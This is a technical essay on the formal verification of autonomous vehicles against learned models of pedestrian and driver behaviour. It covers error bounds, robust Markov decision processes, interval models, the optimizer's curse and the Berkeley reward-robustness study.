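Designers can also set a probability to zero by hand. According to the NTSB, the Uber software in the Tempe crash treated any unclassified object as static and did not consider it a possible obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path. In effect, the software assigned zero probability to an unclassified person walking into the road.

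An engineer can repair the model by giving every physically possible action a small minimum probability, but this can make the proof fail. If an action always leads to a collision and has a probability of one in a million per step, the probability of a collision over 1,000 steps is about 0.1%, which is a thousand times a target of one in a million. The engineer can also ask for a proof that covers a range of probabilities, provided the range extends above zero for actions that nobody has recorded.

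### A property with no time limit

Some requirements have no deadline, such as that a car never hits anyone or that a delivery robot eventually arrives. For these, even the smallest error in the human model can reverse the verified result. Suppose the model's pedestrian never steps out, but the real one does so with probability ε at each step, where ε is one in a billion. The model gives a probability of 0 that she ever steps out, while the true probability is 1 if she waits forever. Making ε smaller only delays the event, which takes 1/ε steps on average.

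A tiny error in the human model can also change a verified probability from 0 to 1. Suppose a pedestrian blocks a robot's path, and the model gives her a one in a billion chance of moving at each step. The checker will compute that the robot eventually gets through with probability 1. If she never moves, the true probability is 0. Spork and colleagues describe three states, each within ε of the others, from which a system reaches its goal with probability 0, 1/2 and 1.

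The error has a finite bound again if failure is impossible from the same states in the model as in reality. Spork and colleagues prove that the error is then at most ε times the expected number of steps until the system either fails or reaches one of those states. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb also walks away for good with probability 0.05 at each step. If the fitted probability that she steps out is 0.001 per step, the encounter lasts about 20 steps on average in the model, so the error is at most about 2 percentage points over any length of time. The model gives a 1.96% chance that she ever steps out. If the true probability is 0.002 per step, the correct figure is 3.85%, so the error is 1.89 points, just within the bound.

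The agreement about impossible states is an extra assumption. A model that wrongly gives stepping out probability zero breaks it.

### Controllers that profit from the model's mistakes

Engineers often use a human model twice, first to choose the car's controller and then to certify it. The Hε bound still applies if ε holds in every state that any candidate controller could reach, since the proof works for each controller separately. But using the model twice makes the certificate more likely to overstate the car's safety than to understate it.

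Suppose a car has ten possible plans for passing a pedestrian, and each truly fails 1% of the time. The model estimates each failure probability with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The optimiser picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which averages about 0.54%. With 100 plans, the lowest estimate averages about 0.25%. The chosen plan still fails 1% of the time, so the wider search only makes the certificate understate the risk by more.

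Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces it to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the lowest estimate is, on average, no higher than the lowest of the average estimates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that the optimizer can exploit prediction errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

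The engineer can partly remedy estimation error by keeping back some recordings during the search, fitting a second model to them and using that model to certify the chosen plan. The second model's errors did not influence the choice, so they do not systematically favour the plan. But if both models are misspecified in the same way, the same error will remain in the second.

Pedestrians tend to step out more often in front of faster cars. If the human model leaves this out, a controller can drive faster without any increase in predicted crossings. The optimiser will then choose the higher speed to save time, and the certificate will not account for the added risk.

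Uber's software made a plan with a similar flaw just before the Tempe crash. The NTSB timeline shows that 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Elaine Herzberg as an unknown object, predicted that she would stay still, and planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the plan would have avoided her only if she stopped. Within 0.3 seconds, the maneuver was no longer possible.

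*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is inevitable when the set of available controllers is rich enough. Its definition of exploitation is all-or-nothing, so the theorem does not quantify the resulting harm. The paper also finds conditions that rule out exploitation under a looser definition. Lobel and Parr show that, in the worst case, the optimised controller's true performance can fall short of the best possible by twice the simulation bound, because the model may overestimate the controller that the optimiser chooses and underestimate the best one.

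### When recovery makes the error smaller

In many systems, the effects of an error fade. Suppose a pedestrian becomes distracted with probability 0.01 per step in the model and 0.011 in reality, and recovers with probability 0.2 in both. In the long run, she is distracted 4.8% of the time in the model and 5.2% in reality. The gap stays below half a percentage point whether after 100 steps or a million, although Hε reaches 10 percentage points after 100 steps. D'Innocenzo and colleagues prove more generally that the error does not accumulate if the influence of a system's starting state fades quickly enough.

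That result helps with questions such as how often people will block a robot's path. It helps much less in proving that no collision occurs within a given time, because once a collision occurs, the system stays in the collision state.

For collisions, the car's ability to respond matters more. An error of ε only moves that much probability from some next states to others, while the Hε bound treats every error as if it led straight to failure. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest failure probabilities, computed with the fitted model, among the possible next states. These must include any states that people can reach but to which the model gives zero probability. Each step then adds at most εδ to the error in the failure probability, and if δ is the same at every step, the bound becomes Hεδ. This refines a step in the standard proof that Lobel and Parr reproduce, which uses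 the largest possible value of δ.

Suppose the car avoids 99% of the pedestrians who step out, the model has this figure exactly right, and the pedestrians it avoids then return to the kerb. The probability of a collision over 100 steps is about 0.1% in the model and 0.2% in reality. The difference is about 0.1 percentage points, a hundredth of the bound Hε.

Recovery also depends on how the person behaves after the surprise. If small errors lead to larger ones, as they probably did for the neural-network drivers in the previous section, ε grows as the encounter goes wrong. When a pedestrian is already in front of a braking car, the outcome may depend on whether she stops, runs or steps back, so δ is close to 1 and errors count in full. The human model has to be most accurate at these moments, but ordinary traffic recordings contain very few of them.

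## Can one proof cover every model close to the fitted one?

The Hε bound is applied after the model checker has finished, to allow for error in the fitted model. An engineer can instead build the error into the model by replacing each fitted probability with a range and seeking a proof that holds for all values in those ranges. The uncertainty set is the set of models this proof must cover.

Suppose an engineer records 1,000 time steps at the kerb, each lasting a tenth of a second, and a pedestrian steps out in 2 of them. The fitted probability is 0.002 per step, which gives a 2% chance that a pedestrian steps out within ten steps. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0002 to 0.0072 per step, so the risk over ten steps could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. A robust check accepts the requirement "below 10%" because it holds for every value in the interval, but rejects "below 5%",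 which holds for the fitted value but not for the whole interval.

### Robust value iteration

In a larger model, the worst case is harder to find because raising one probability lowers others. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a game. The machine chooses actions, and an opponent, which researchers call nature, chooses the probabilities from the uncertainty set. The model checkers PRISM and Storm can solve these games.

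Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, solve the game by working backwards from the deadline. Let V_k(s) be the worst-case probability of failing within k steps from state s. V_0 is 1 in failed states and 0 elsewhere. Failed states keep the value 1, and every other state follows the rule

V_{k+1}(s) = min over a of max over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V_k(s′).

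Here P(s,a) is the set of allowed probabilities for the next state s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all next states. The formula uses the most dangerous allowed probabilities for each action, and the machine then picks the action with the lowest resulting risk. If the controller is already fixed, the minimum over actions drops out. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the most dangerous allowed probability is always 0.0072, so the risk is 0.72% after one step, 1.43% after two and 7.0% after ten.

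When each probability has its own interval, the worst-case probabilities are easy to compute. Suppose a pedestrian in front of a braking car may stop, run on or step back. The fitted probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, each uncertain by 0.1 either way, and the chances of a collision after each action are 20%, 5% and 1%. The calculation starts from the lower limits of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which leaves 0.3 to assign. Stopping is the most dangerous action, so it gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.7. Running on is the next most dangerous and gets the remaining 0.1. The collision risk rises from 13.2% with the fitted probabilities to 15.1%.

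Intervals can be too cautious because they bound each probability separately, so the worst case may put several at their limits together even when the data make that combination unlikely. Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer a likelihood region, which contains every set of probabilities under which the recorded counts would be nearly as likely as under the best fit. The region is convex, meaning any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed, and the recursion then takes only slightly more computation than the ordinary one.

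### The independence assumption

The recursion finds the worst case separately in each state. This is correct only if nature's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another, a property called rectangularity. Human behavior often lacks this property, because one trait can affect what a person does in many situations.

Suppose a pedestrian's hurry is a number θ between 0.1 and 0.3. She steps out with probability θ and, once in the road, dawdles with probability 1 − θ, which causes a collision. If θ is the same at the kerb and in the road, the collision risk is θ(1 − θ), which is at most 21%. A rectangular set allows θ to be 0.3 at the kerb and 0.1 in the road, so the computed worst-case risk is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. The proof is still valid, but its bound is too high because it includes a combination of behaviours that no single θ can produce.

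Keeping the link between states makes the best robust plan harder to compute. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) point out in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* that finding this plan without rectangularity is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their method uses the link to rule out impossible combinations, then encloses the remaining models in a larger set that is easier to solve. In their tests, it gave substantially tighter results than separate intervals. The method only works if the formulas connecting the probabilities are known in advance. They might be for a radio channel, but there is no established formula for how hurry affects each of a pedestrian's choices.

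The recursion also allows the worst-case probabilities to change at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that statistical data better fit a model whose probabilities are unknown but constant. They solve the changing version because it is easier and its worst case is at least as bad as the constant version's. This extra caution is useful with people, such as a pedestrian who grows impatient or reacts to something the model leaves out. The proof still covers her if her chance of stepping out at each moment, given everything that has happened so far, stays within the interval.

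Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, showed that such checks can run in time polynomial in the size of the model and the requirement. If the requirement has a deadline, the running time also grows in proportion to the number of steps. An earlier method for intervals listed every corner of each uncertainty set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Puggelli and colleagues instead replaced nature's maximisation with an equivalent minimisation, which turns the problem into one convex program of manageable size.

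On a model with about 1.3 million states and transitions, their tool took 22 minutes, while PRISM took 34 minutes on the model without uncertainty. Their tool failed to finish within an hour on a model with 14 million, which PRISM solved in 31 minutes. They also checked a protocol that devices use to choose network addresses. Allowing for uncertainty in the message loss rate raised the computed probability of missing a deadline up to about tenfold.

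### A Berkeley study of distracted drivers

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) is an early application of these methods to human behaviour. Volunteers drove four courses in a car simulator while a phone app prompted them to answer calls or texts. This produced over an hour of training data. A Kinect camera tracked their wrists, elbows and shoulders, and the simulator logged the steering angle every 30 milliseconds.

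For each driver, a clustering algorithm sorted the moments into 50 types of road situation and split each type into three by the driver's posture, giving 150 clusters. The researchers used the steering that followed the moments in a cluster as the prediction for the next 1.2 seconds. They ran this steering through a model of a car travelling at about 60 mph and took the shares of the resulting paths that ended in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road as the fitted probabilities.

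They then joined clusters into a Markov chain for a road with a straight, a right turn, a left turn and another straight. The chain has 16 locations. Seven are on the road and come in an attentive and a distracted version, seven are off the road, and two mark the end of the manoeuvre. A second chain describes the same road without an obstacle before the first turn. For attentive and distracted driving, the researchers computed the highest and lowest probability of four outcomes:

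- leaving the road
- finishing without swerving
- finishing without leaving the right lane
- finishing without braking.

Distraction and the obstacle both made leaving the road more likely. Of the three drivers, the second often ended up in the left lane and the third rarely braked. The computed risk of leaving the road was significantly lower with the fitted probabilities alone than with either kind of uncertainty set, and intervals gave higher figures than likelihood regions. Lowering the "confidence level" from 99% to 60% widened the sets and raised the worst-case risk.

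That confidence level does not have its usual statistical meaning. For a fitted probability p₀ and a level CL, the interval is

[CL × p₀, (2 − CL) × p₀].

At the 95% level, the interval extends 5% either side of the estimate, however much data there is. For the pedestrian who stepped out in 2 of 1,000 moments, the interval would be 0.0019 to 0.0021, far narrower than the true 95% interval of 0.0002 to 0.0072. An action missing from the data keeps a probability of zero. Under this rule, a route of four transitions can become at most 22% more likely at the 95% level, but up to 3.8 times as likely at 60%. The study's results therefore show how sensitive the model is to error, but they don't bound the error that remains after learning from an hour of driving. Sadigh and colleagues compared the computed probabilities only with one another, not with how often the drivers left the road.

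### The distracted pedestrian

The Berkeley researchers could model distraction with separate states because a camera recorded each driver's posture. Recordings of pedestrians often have no such label. Suppose one pedestrian in ten is distracted and steps out with probability 0.02 per step, while the other nine never step out. The pooled probability is again 0.002, so the engineer gets the same data and the same interval. But a distracted pedestrian has an 18% chance of stepping out within ten steps, well above the proof's upper bound of 7%.

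Her probability of 0.02 lies above the interval, and more data move the interval's upper limit further below it. After 100,000 moments with 200 steps into the road, the interval is 0.0017 to 0.0023, and the worst-case risk over ten steps falls to 2.3%. The average risk over all pedestrians is 1.8%, so the bound is correct for the population. The interval measures uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as the sample grows even though the differences between people stay the same.

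With enough recordings, an engineer could detect the mixture's effect on the data. Distracted pedestrians step out early, so few remain among those who have waited a long time, and the rate of stepping out falls from 0.002 at the start to about 0.0003 after ten seconds. Adding waiting time to the model's state would correct the average rate at each moment, but it would not give a distracted pedestrian's risk.

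An engineer who knows about distraction can add it to the model as a hidden state, or raise the upper limit to 0.02 for everybody. Raising the limit is simple and covers a distracted pedestrian, but the car must then treat every pedestrian as an 18% risk. Either way, the engineer needs to know how much people differ, which a confidence interval for the average doesn't measure.

Even for the average, the interval can be too narrow if the moments are not independent. Suppose the 100,000 moments come from 100 commuters, each recorded 1,000 times over several weeks, and the same people are always distracted. For differences between people, the sample size is only 100, so the sample could easily contain 14 distracted commuters instead of 10. The estimate would then be about 0.0028, with an interval from 0.0025 to 0.0031 that misses the true average of 0.002.

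### What learning theory guarantees

Schnitzer and colleagues describe the standard way to learn an interval model. The engineer counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and computes a confidence interval for every probability. If an action has never been tried in some state, its intervals there run from 0 to 1. To be 95% confident that all the intervals are right at once, the engineer divides the allowed 5% chance of error among them. The true model lies in the uncertainty set with probability at least 95%, so a worst-case result computed from the set holds for the true model with the same confidence.

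The number of unknown probabilities therefore affects the width of each interval. The table shows what different uncertainty sets imply for an estimated probability of 0.002.

| Uncertainty set | Highest probability per step | Worst-case risk over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value only | 0.0020 | 2.0% |
| Berkeley rule at "95%" | 0.0021 | 2.1% |
| 95% interval from 1,000 moments | 0.0072 | 7.0% |
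| The same, but one of 1,000 unknown probabilities | 0.0154 | 14% |
| 95% interval from 100,000 moments | 0.0023 | 2.3% |
| True value for a distracted pedestrian | 0.0200 | 18% |

The worst-case risk also depends on the type of interval. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that ignores how rare an event is, gives an upper limit of 0.045 from 1,000 moments and a worst-case risk of 37%. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) uses much tighter intervals designed for counts of this kind. Some learning methods give no guarantee from a finite sample. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways to estimate an unknown MDP, and only one gives such a guarantee, though all three approach the true probabilities as the data grow without limit.

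Suppose every recorded encounter starts at the same state and ends either in failure or with a return to the start. A Markov chain fitted by counting transitions then gives a probability of failure per encounter that exactly equals the share of recordings that ended in failure. This happens because recorded arrivals equal recorded departures at every state in between, and the fitted chain reproduces those flows. The result holds even if people's behaviour depends on their past, but for this question the chain adds nothing to counting failures directly and needs just as many encounters. The equality applies only to the controller that was running during the recordings.

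Engineers usually want one learned model to answer many questions. No procedure can guarantee, from a finite sample, that a learned chain is accurate for every requirement in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing sequences of events. A narrower guarantee is possible for requirements such as "the system eventually reaches state s" or "the system stays in safe states". It depends on how quickly the outcome is settled. Let η be the total error in the probabilities leaving any one state, and let c be the smallest chance that an undecided system will, within ℓ steps, either reach the target or lose all chance of reaching it. The result is then wrong by less than

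ℓη/c.

In the earlier pedestrian example, the pedestrian walks away for good with probability 0.05 at each time step, and steps out with probability 0.001 in the fitted model and 0.002 in reality. With ℓ = 1, η = 0.002 and c = 0.051, the bound is 3.9 percentage points. The actual error is 1.89 points.

This guarantee assumes we know which transitions are possible. Engineers can then give each possible but unseen transition a small positive probability, a correction called Laplace smoothing. For simple questions about reaching a state, interval methods require less prior knowledge. If an action never occurs in 1,000 observed moments, the interval for its probability runs from 0 to 0.0037, so the proof accounts for the action as long as the model lists it.

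Intervals that include zero make more complex requirements harder to verify, because nature can set a probability to zero and so remove a transition from the model. According to *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), verification then becomes similar to solving a game and needs a special type of automaton. Many methods avoid the problem by assuming that the possible transitions are known and replacing each zero lower bound with a tiny positive number.

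That replacement can determine the result, as with the pedestrian who blocks a robot's path. If her chance of moving at each step has an interval from 0 to 0.01, the worst-case probability that the robot ever gets through is 0. Raising the lower limit to one in a billion makes that probability 1. The data cannot distinguish the two cases, so the result depends on the engineer's belief that she will move eventually.

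For software, such beliefs are often well founded. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) takes a model's structure from program code or design diagrams and estimates only its probabilities. In one example, a web server's success rate has a 99% interval from 0.76 to 0.98, which is too wide to show whether the server meets a requirement of 0.92. The paper's tool then picks which components to test further. A pedestrian has no design diagram, and engineers cannot test her attention separately from her judgement of speed. All these methods also assume that the chosen states contain everything relevant to the next step, which is false for the distracted pedestrian.

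### Checking the intervals against new data

A confidence interval applies to the place where the data came from. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for when a system moves somewhere new. It deals with errors in machine vision, not human behaviour, but the method could apply to any interval model.

The method first builds probability intervals from training data and computes the worst-case probability of success. It then uses data from the new environment and Bayes' rule to estimate which probabilities are plausible in each state. The share of this updated belief that falls inside the old intervals measures how well the guarantee transfers. With some confidence, the old intervals cover the new environment, and if they do, the system succeeds with at least the worst-case probability already computed.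 Wider intervals increase that confidence but lower the guaranteed probability of success.

In one test, a simulated robot moved towards a target whose position it could only estimate. The verified success rate was at least 58%. In four data sets from the original environment, the robot always succeeded, and the check gave confidence values between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with biased position estimates, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the check gave a confidence of zero each time. The check separated the two groups perfectly, but all ten biases were large. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not conclusively label the resulting environments as inside or outside the model.

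The reported confidence is also too weak to serve as the confidence level of a proof. The theorem requires the intervals to be right in every state at once, while the experiments report the median over the states. The robot's model divides space into 576 tiles. If the intervals had an independent 78% chance of being right in each tile, the chance that they were right in all of them would be about 1 in 10⁶². Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with little data pulled the minimum down too far, and it works well as an alarm.

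Such a check could detect a change in the mix of pedestrians. Suppose a car verified with the interval of 0.0017 to 0.0023 moves to a street outside a bar, where two pedestrians in ten are distracted and the pooled rate is 0.004. If pedestrians step into the road in 40 of 10,000 new moments, the check would give less than a 0.1% chance that the old interval still applies. On the original street, where the pooled rate is still 0.002, the car would pass with enough new data, even though one pedestrian in ten there would have an 18% risk of stepping out, against a verified limit of 2.3%.

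## How wrong can a learned driver model be before a verified car crashes?

The uncertainty sets of the previous section put the error into transition probabilities. When the human model is a reward function, an engineer can put the error into the reward instead. Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, who had also worked on the Berkeley study of distracted drivers, did this in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (2019) for a car that uses a learned reward function to predict a driver and plan around her. They examined what the driver might do if her true reward differs slightly from the learned one, and whether the car would still avoid a crash.

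The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, much like the one Siebinga and colleagues tested, with the vehicle's heading added. The car plans a fixed number of time steps ahead. For each possible plan, it predicts that the driver will respond with the actions that maximise her learned reward, then picks the plan with the best predicted result. For example, it might move into her lane because it predicts that she will make room to protect herself.

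Let R be the learned reward, R† the true one, and ξ a trajectory, meaning a starting position together with the actions of both car and driver. The analysis assumes that

|R(ξ) − R†(ξ)| < δ for every trajectory ξ.

The true reward can include features the designer missed, and it need not be a weighted sum. A large enough δ therefore covers misspecification as well as estimation error. The true and learned rewards are both totals over the planning period, so an error of 0.01 in each of ten steps adds up to 0.1.

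### The theorem

The researchers hold the car's plan fixed and look for the driver's actions that are worst for the car. The actions must be the driver's best choice under some reward within δ of the learned one. There are infinitely many such rewards, but the theorem makes it unnecessary to search through them. Let u* be the driver's best actions under the learned reward. Some reward within δ makes the actions u her best choice exactly when

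R(u) > R(u*) − 2δ.

One half of the proof takes a single line. If u is best under R†, then

R(u) > R†(u) − δ ≥ R†(u*) − δ > R(u*) − 2δ.

The outer steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because the driver prefers u to u* under her true reward.

For the other half, take any u that meets the condition and construct a reward that makes it the best choice. Set R†(u) = R(u) + δ, and set R†(u′) = R(u′) − δ for all other actions u′. Then

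R†(u) > R(u*) − δ ≥ R(u′) − δ = R†(u′).

The construction has a small error, because this reward is exactly δ away from R and the assumption requires less than δ. A slightly smaller number fixes it, since R(u) is strictly above the cut-off.

Suppose the learned reward gives a driver 1.00 for holding her speed as a car moves into her lane, 0.93 for slowing down and 0.85 for speeding up. If δ is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.80, so she might do any of the three. The constructed reward is 0.95 for speeding up, 0.90 for holding her speed and 0.83 for slowing down, which makes speeding up her best choice. If δ is 0.07, the cut-off rises to 0.86, which rules out speeding up.

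Nobody has preferences like the constructed reward, which gives a bonus of 2δ to one exact sequence of steering and pedal movements and nothing to a sequence that differs by a thousandth of a degree. A more believable reward, in which the driver considers everything above a certain standard equally good, leads to the same set of actions. In the example, capping the learned rewards at 0.85 and adding 0.075 to each makes all three actions worth 0.925 to her, and changes no value by more than 0.075. She might then speed up because she has no reason not to. The theorem therefore covers drivers who settle for "good enough", as many people probably do. The analysis is still unrealistic in that it always picks the good-enough action that is worst for the car.

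### Estimating δ from 100 comparisons

Nobody can observe a driver's true reward, so Sadigh and colleagues estimated the error in the learned reward by asking a person which of two trajectories she preferred. Let R be the learned reward and e the true reward minus R. If she prefers A to B, then R(A) + e(A) > R(B) + e(B), so the difference χ = e(A) − e(B) is greater than R(B) − R(A), which the researchers can compute. If she prefers B, χ is less than that number. Each answer shows only which side of a known threshold χ lies on.

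The method treats the values of χ as independent draws from one distribution. It sorts the thresholds and estimates the probability that χ falls below each one. It chooses the probabilities that make the answers most likely, while requiring that the probabilities never decrease as the threshold rises. Six invented answers show how it works.

| Learned reward of B minus A | Person prefers | χ is | Estimated chance that χ is below this threshold |
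|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | A | above −0.3 | 0 |
| −0.2 | A | above −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | B | below −0.1 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | A | above 0.1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | B | below 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | B | below 0.3 | 1 |

The third and fourth answers conflict with a rising probability, so the method pools them and assigns both a probability of one half, the share of "below" answers in the pool. In general, the method finds the pools by drawing a path that goes one unit right for each "above" and one unit up for each "below". The lower edge of the path's convex hull has the shape of a string stretched tightly underneath the path from start to finish. Each straight piece of this edge marks one pool, and the pool's probability is the piece's rise divided by the sum of its rise and run. Sorting is the slowest step, so the method is fast even with many answers.

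The engineer then chooses δ so that |χ| exceeds 2δ with probability less than ε. In the invented example, the estimated distribution keeps χ between −0.2 and 0.2, which would justify a δ of 0.1 with ε practically zero, based on six answers. The estimate is the best-fitting distribution and includes no margin for error from asking too few questions.

Statisticians already knew this estimator. *Maximum smoothed likelihood estimation and smoothed maximum likelihood estimation* (2010) credits the convex-hull construction to Groeneboom and Wellner in 1992. According to *Confidence intervals for the current status model* (2016), its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of answers. Making the estimate ten times as accurate would therefore take about 100,000 answers instead of 100. The error can shrink faster if the distribution is assumed to have a particular shape, such as the normal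 curve that Sadigh and colleagues also fitted, but the result then depends on that assumption.

### The lane change and the intersection

The researchers simulated two encounters, one where the car changes lanes near a human-driven car and one where it crosses an intersection. Each search took about a quarter of a second.

| | Lane change | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Driver maximises the learned reward | No collision | No collision |
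| The cars pass closer together | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.015 |
| Example of a collision | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.05 |
| Smallest δ at which collisions appear | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| Result at the estimated δ of 0.1 | No collision found | Collision |

The estimate of 0.1 came from 100 comparisons and is reported "for confidence level of ε = 0.74". The paper had earlier defined ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence level, so 0.74 could be either one. If it is the confidence level, about 26% of pairs exceed the limit, and if it is the tolerated error, up to 74% do. Even in the first case, the lane change passed by a margin of 0.01 using a limit that about a quarter of pairs exceed.

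The paper also states that the lane change is unsafe for any reward at least 0.11 away from the learned one. "Any" should be "some", because adding 5 to the value of every trajectory moves the reward by 5 without changing how the person drives.

A δ of 0.1 has no physical unit, but the fitting method suggests a way to interpret it. The method assumes Boltzmann-rational drivers, for whom a trajectory with a slightly lower reward is only slightly less likely. The colliding trajectory at the intersection has a learned reward about 0.05 below the best. If the case studies kept the scale of the fitted rewards, that trajectory is 95% as likely under the human model as the one the car plans for. The colliding trajectory in the lane change would be 80% as likely. The crashes would then be ordinary behaviour under the learned model, even if its reward had no error. The car fails to anticipate them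 because it plans only for the driver's single best response.

### A bound on most pairs is not a bound on all of them

The theorem needs the error bound to hold for every trajectory, or at least for the difference between every two trajectories. The comparisons support a bound that holds for only some share of pairs. Sadigh and colleagues describe the result as a statistical guarantee for the learned reward, but the car is not necessarily safe in the same share of cases.

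The first half of the proof uses the bound only for two trajectories, the one the driver chooses and the one the car predicted. A limit that covers 74% of pairs does not necessarily protect the car in 74% of encounters, because the driver does not choose at random. She picks the trajectory with the highest true reward, which tends to be one whose learned reward is too low.

Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, and 74% of pairs of errors differ by at most 0.2. Besides the predicted trajectory, the driver has one alternative, whose learned reward is 0.25 lower. A check with δ at 0.1 leaves this alternative out, but there is an 8% chance that she prefers it to the predicted trajectory. If she has 100 such alternatives, the chance that she prefers at least one of them rises to 68%. The real increase would be smaller because similar trajectories have similar errors, but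 having more alternatives would still raise the chance.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive a worst-case limit for a closely related problem, in which a robot searches for plans that score well on a reward learned from human preferences. If the errors across N plans have standard deviation σ, picking a single plan can make its learned advantage over the average plan wrong by up to

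σ√(N − 1).

With 256 plans, the limit is 16 times the typical error. In the driver example, σ is about 0.126, so with 100 trajectories the limit is about 1.25, about six times the 0.2 that the check allows for.

In their experiments, one person compared 300 pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm opening a drawer, and the learned reward agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back for testing. When the robot searched hard for plans that scored well on this reward, it failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs. The imitation policy that the search started from opened it in all 10 runs. The held-back comparisons did not reveal this failure because they tested the reward on recorded behaviour, and the search had found plans that were not in the recordings.

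Bakshi and Bose got better results by testing the reward on 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans and limiting the search accordingly. When the simulator ranked the pairs by true reward, the robot kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's score on the drawer and a second task. When the person who had supplied the original comparisons ranked them instead, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the learned reward and the test shared some mistakes. The equivalent for the car would be to ask drivers who did not supply the training data about near-collisions and the manoeuvres found by the search for crashes.

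Comparisons also measure what people say they prefer, which may differ from how they drive. Someone who picks the clip with the larger gap may still tailgate when late for work. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge the difference but consider stated preferences a reasonable estimate for this purpose. If people prefer safer driving than they practise, the estimated δ could be too small for risky manoeuvres in particular.

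A nearly correct human model also does not guarantee a small δ. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of how people choose can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

### A search that finds no crash

Verification proves that no allowed behaviour leads to a crash, while falsification searches for one that does. Finding a crash proves that one is possible in the model, but an unsuccessful search may have missed one. Despite its title, the Berkeley paper uses falsification. Its theorem specifies exactly which driver actions to consider, but a numerical optimiser then searches them by changing one trajectory in small steps to make it worse for the car. The optimiser can stop when no small change makes the trajectory worse, even if a very different one would cause a collision.

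The paper's results suggest that this happened. Raising δ allows the driver more actions, so the worst outcome for the car can only get worse or stay the same. But at the intersection, the computed outcome sometimes improved as δ rose. Sadigh and colleagues suspect that the optimiser got stuck. The thresholds of 0.11 and 0.025 are therefore upper limits, since a better search might find collisions at smaller values. The collision found at the intersection is still valid, but finding no collision in the lane change at 0.1 does not prove that none is possible.

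Other falsification tools have the same weakness. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four search algorithms on systems with AI controllers. Each algorithm missed failures in at least one system where another algorithm found them. Corso and colleagues therefore treat finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks. Falsification is still useful for debugging. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for such searches, simulated variations on a real accident in which a human driver turning left hit an autonomous car at an intersection.

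An engineer could get a proof by dividing the allowed actions into small cells and bounding the outcome in each. But a plan of only five steps, with ten values each for steering and acceleration at each step, has ten billion combinations. The proof would also have to cover every starting position, whereas each case study used one. The analysis also keeps the car's plan fixed for the whole planning period, although the real controller replans after every step. Replanning might avoid some of the collisions, and others could occur after the period ends.

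### Planning for near-best responses

The analysis tests a plan after the car has chosen it, but game theorists have studied how to choose a plan with such responses in mind. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, much as the car and driver do here. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) look for the leader's best strategy when the follower may pick any response whose payoff is within δ of her best, including the one that hurts the leader most. Apart from the factor of two, these are the same responses as in the theorem.

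Gan and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, a leader who uses the robust strategy loses at most an amount proportional to δ when δ is small. Even approximating that strategy closely is NP-hard. A leader who ignores possible errors in the model can lose far more. For example, if a driver's reward is 0.50 for yielding and 0.49 for not yielding, an error slightly above 0.005 in each value can reverse her choice and turn a safe plan into a collision.

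According to *Pure or Unstable* (2026), in almost all games a leader's best strategy is stable against small deviations if it involves no randomising, and unstable if it does. This is reassuring for the Berkeley car, which does not randomise, but the result covers only games with a finite list of actions and does not give a safe value of δ for a particular intersection.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar cut-off, which the designer still has to choose, to the probabilities of a person's actions at every moment. The robot ignores actions below the cut-off and computes the set of states the person could reach through the others. It also updates the probabilities as it observes her. In one test, the model assumed that a person was walking to one of two goals, but she walked straight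 between them. The predicted region was more robust to this mistake than ordinary probabilistic predictions, and smaller than the worst-case reachable set.

### Learning the limits from recorded driving

Two later methods replace stated preferences with recordings of what drivers did. In *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019) used 556 recorded approaches to a traffic light in Ann Arbor, Michigan, as examples of human driving. They used a search tool to generate "non-human" examples that broke norms inferred from the same recordings, and trained neural networks to tell the two apart. They note that the tool may fail to find a violation even when one exists.

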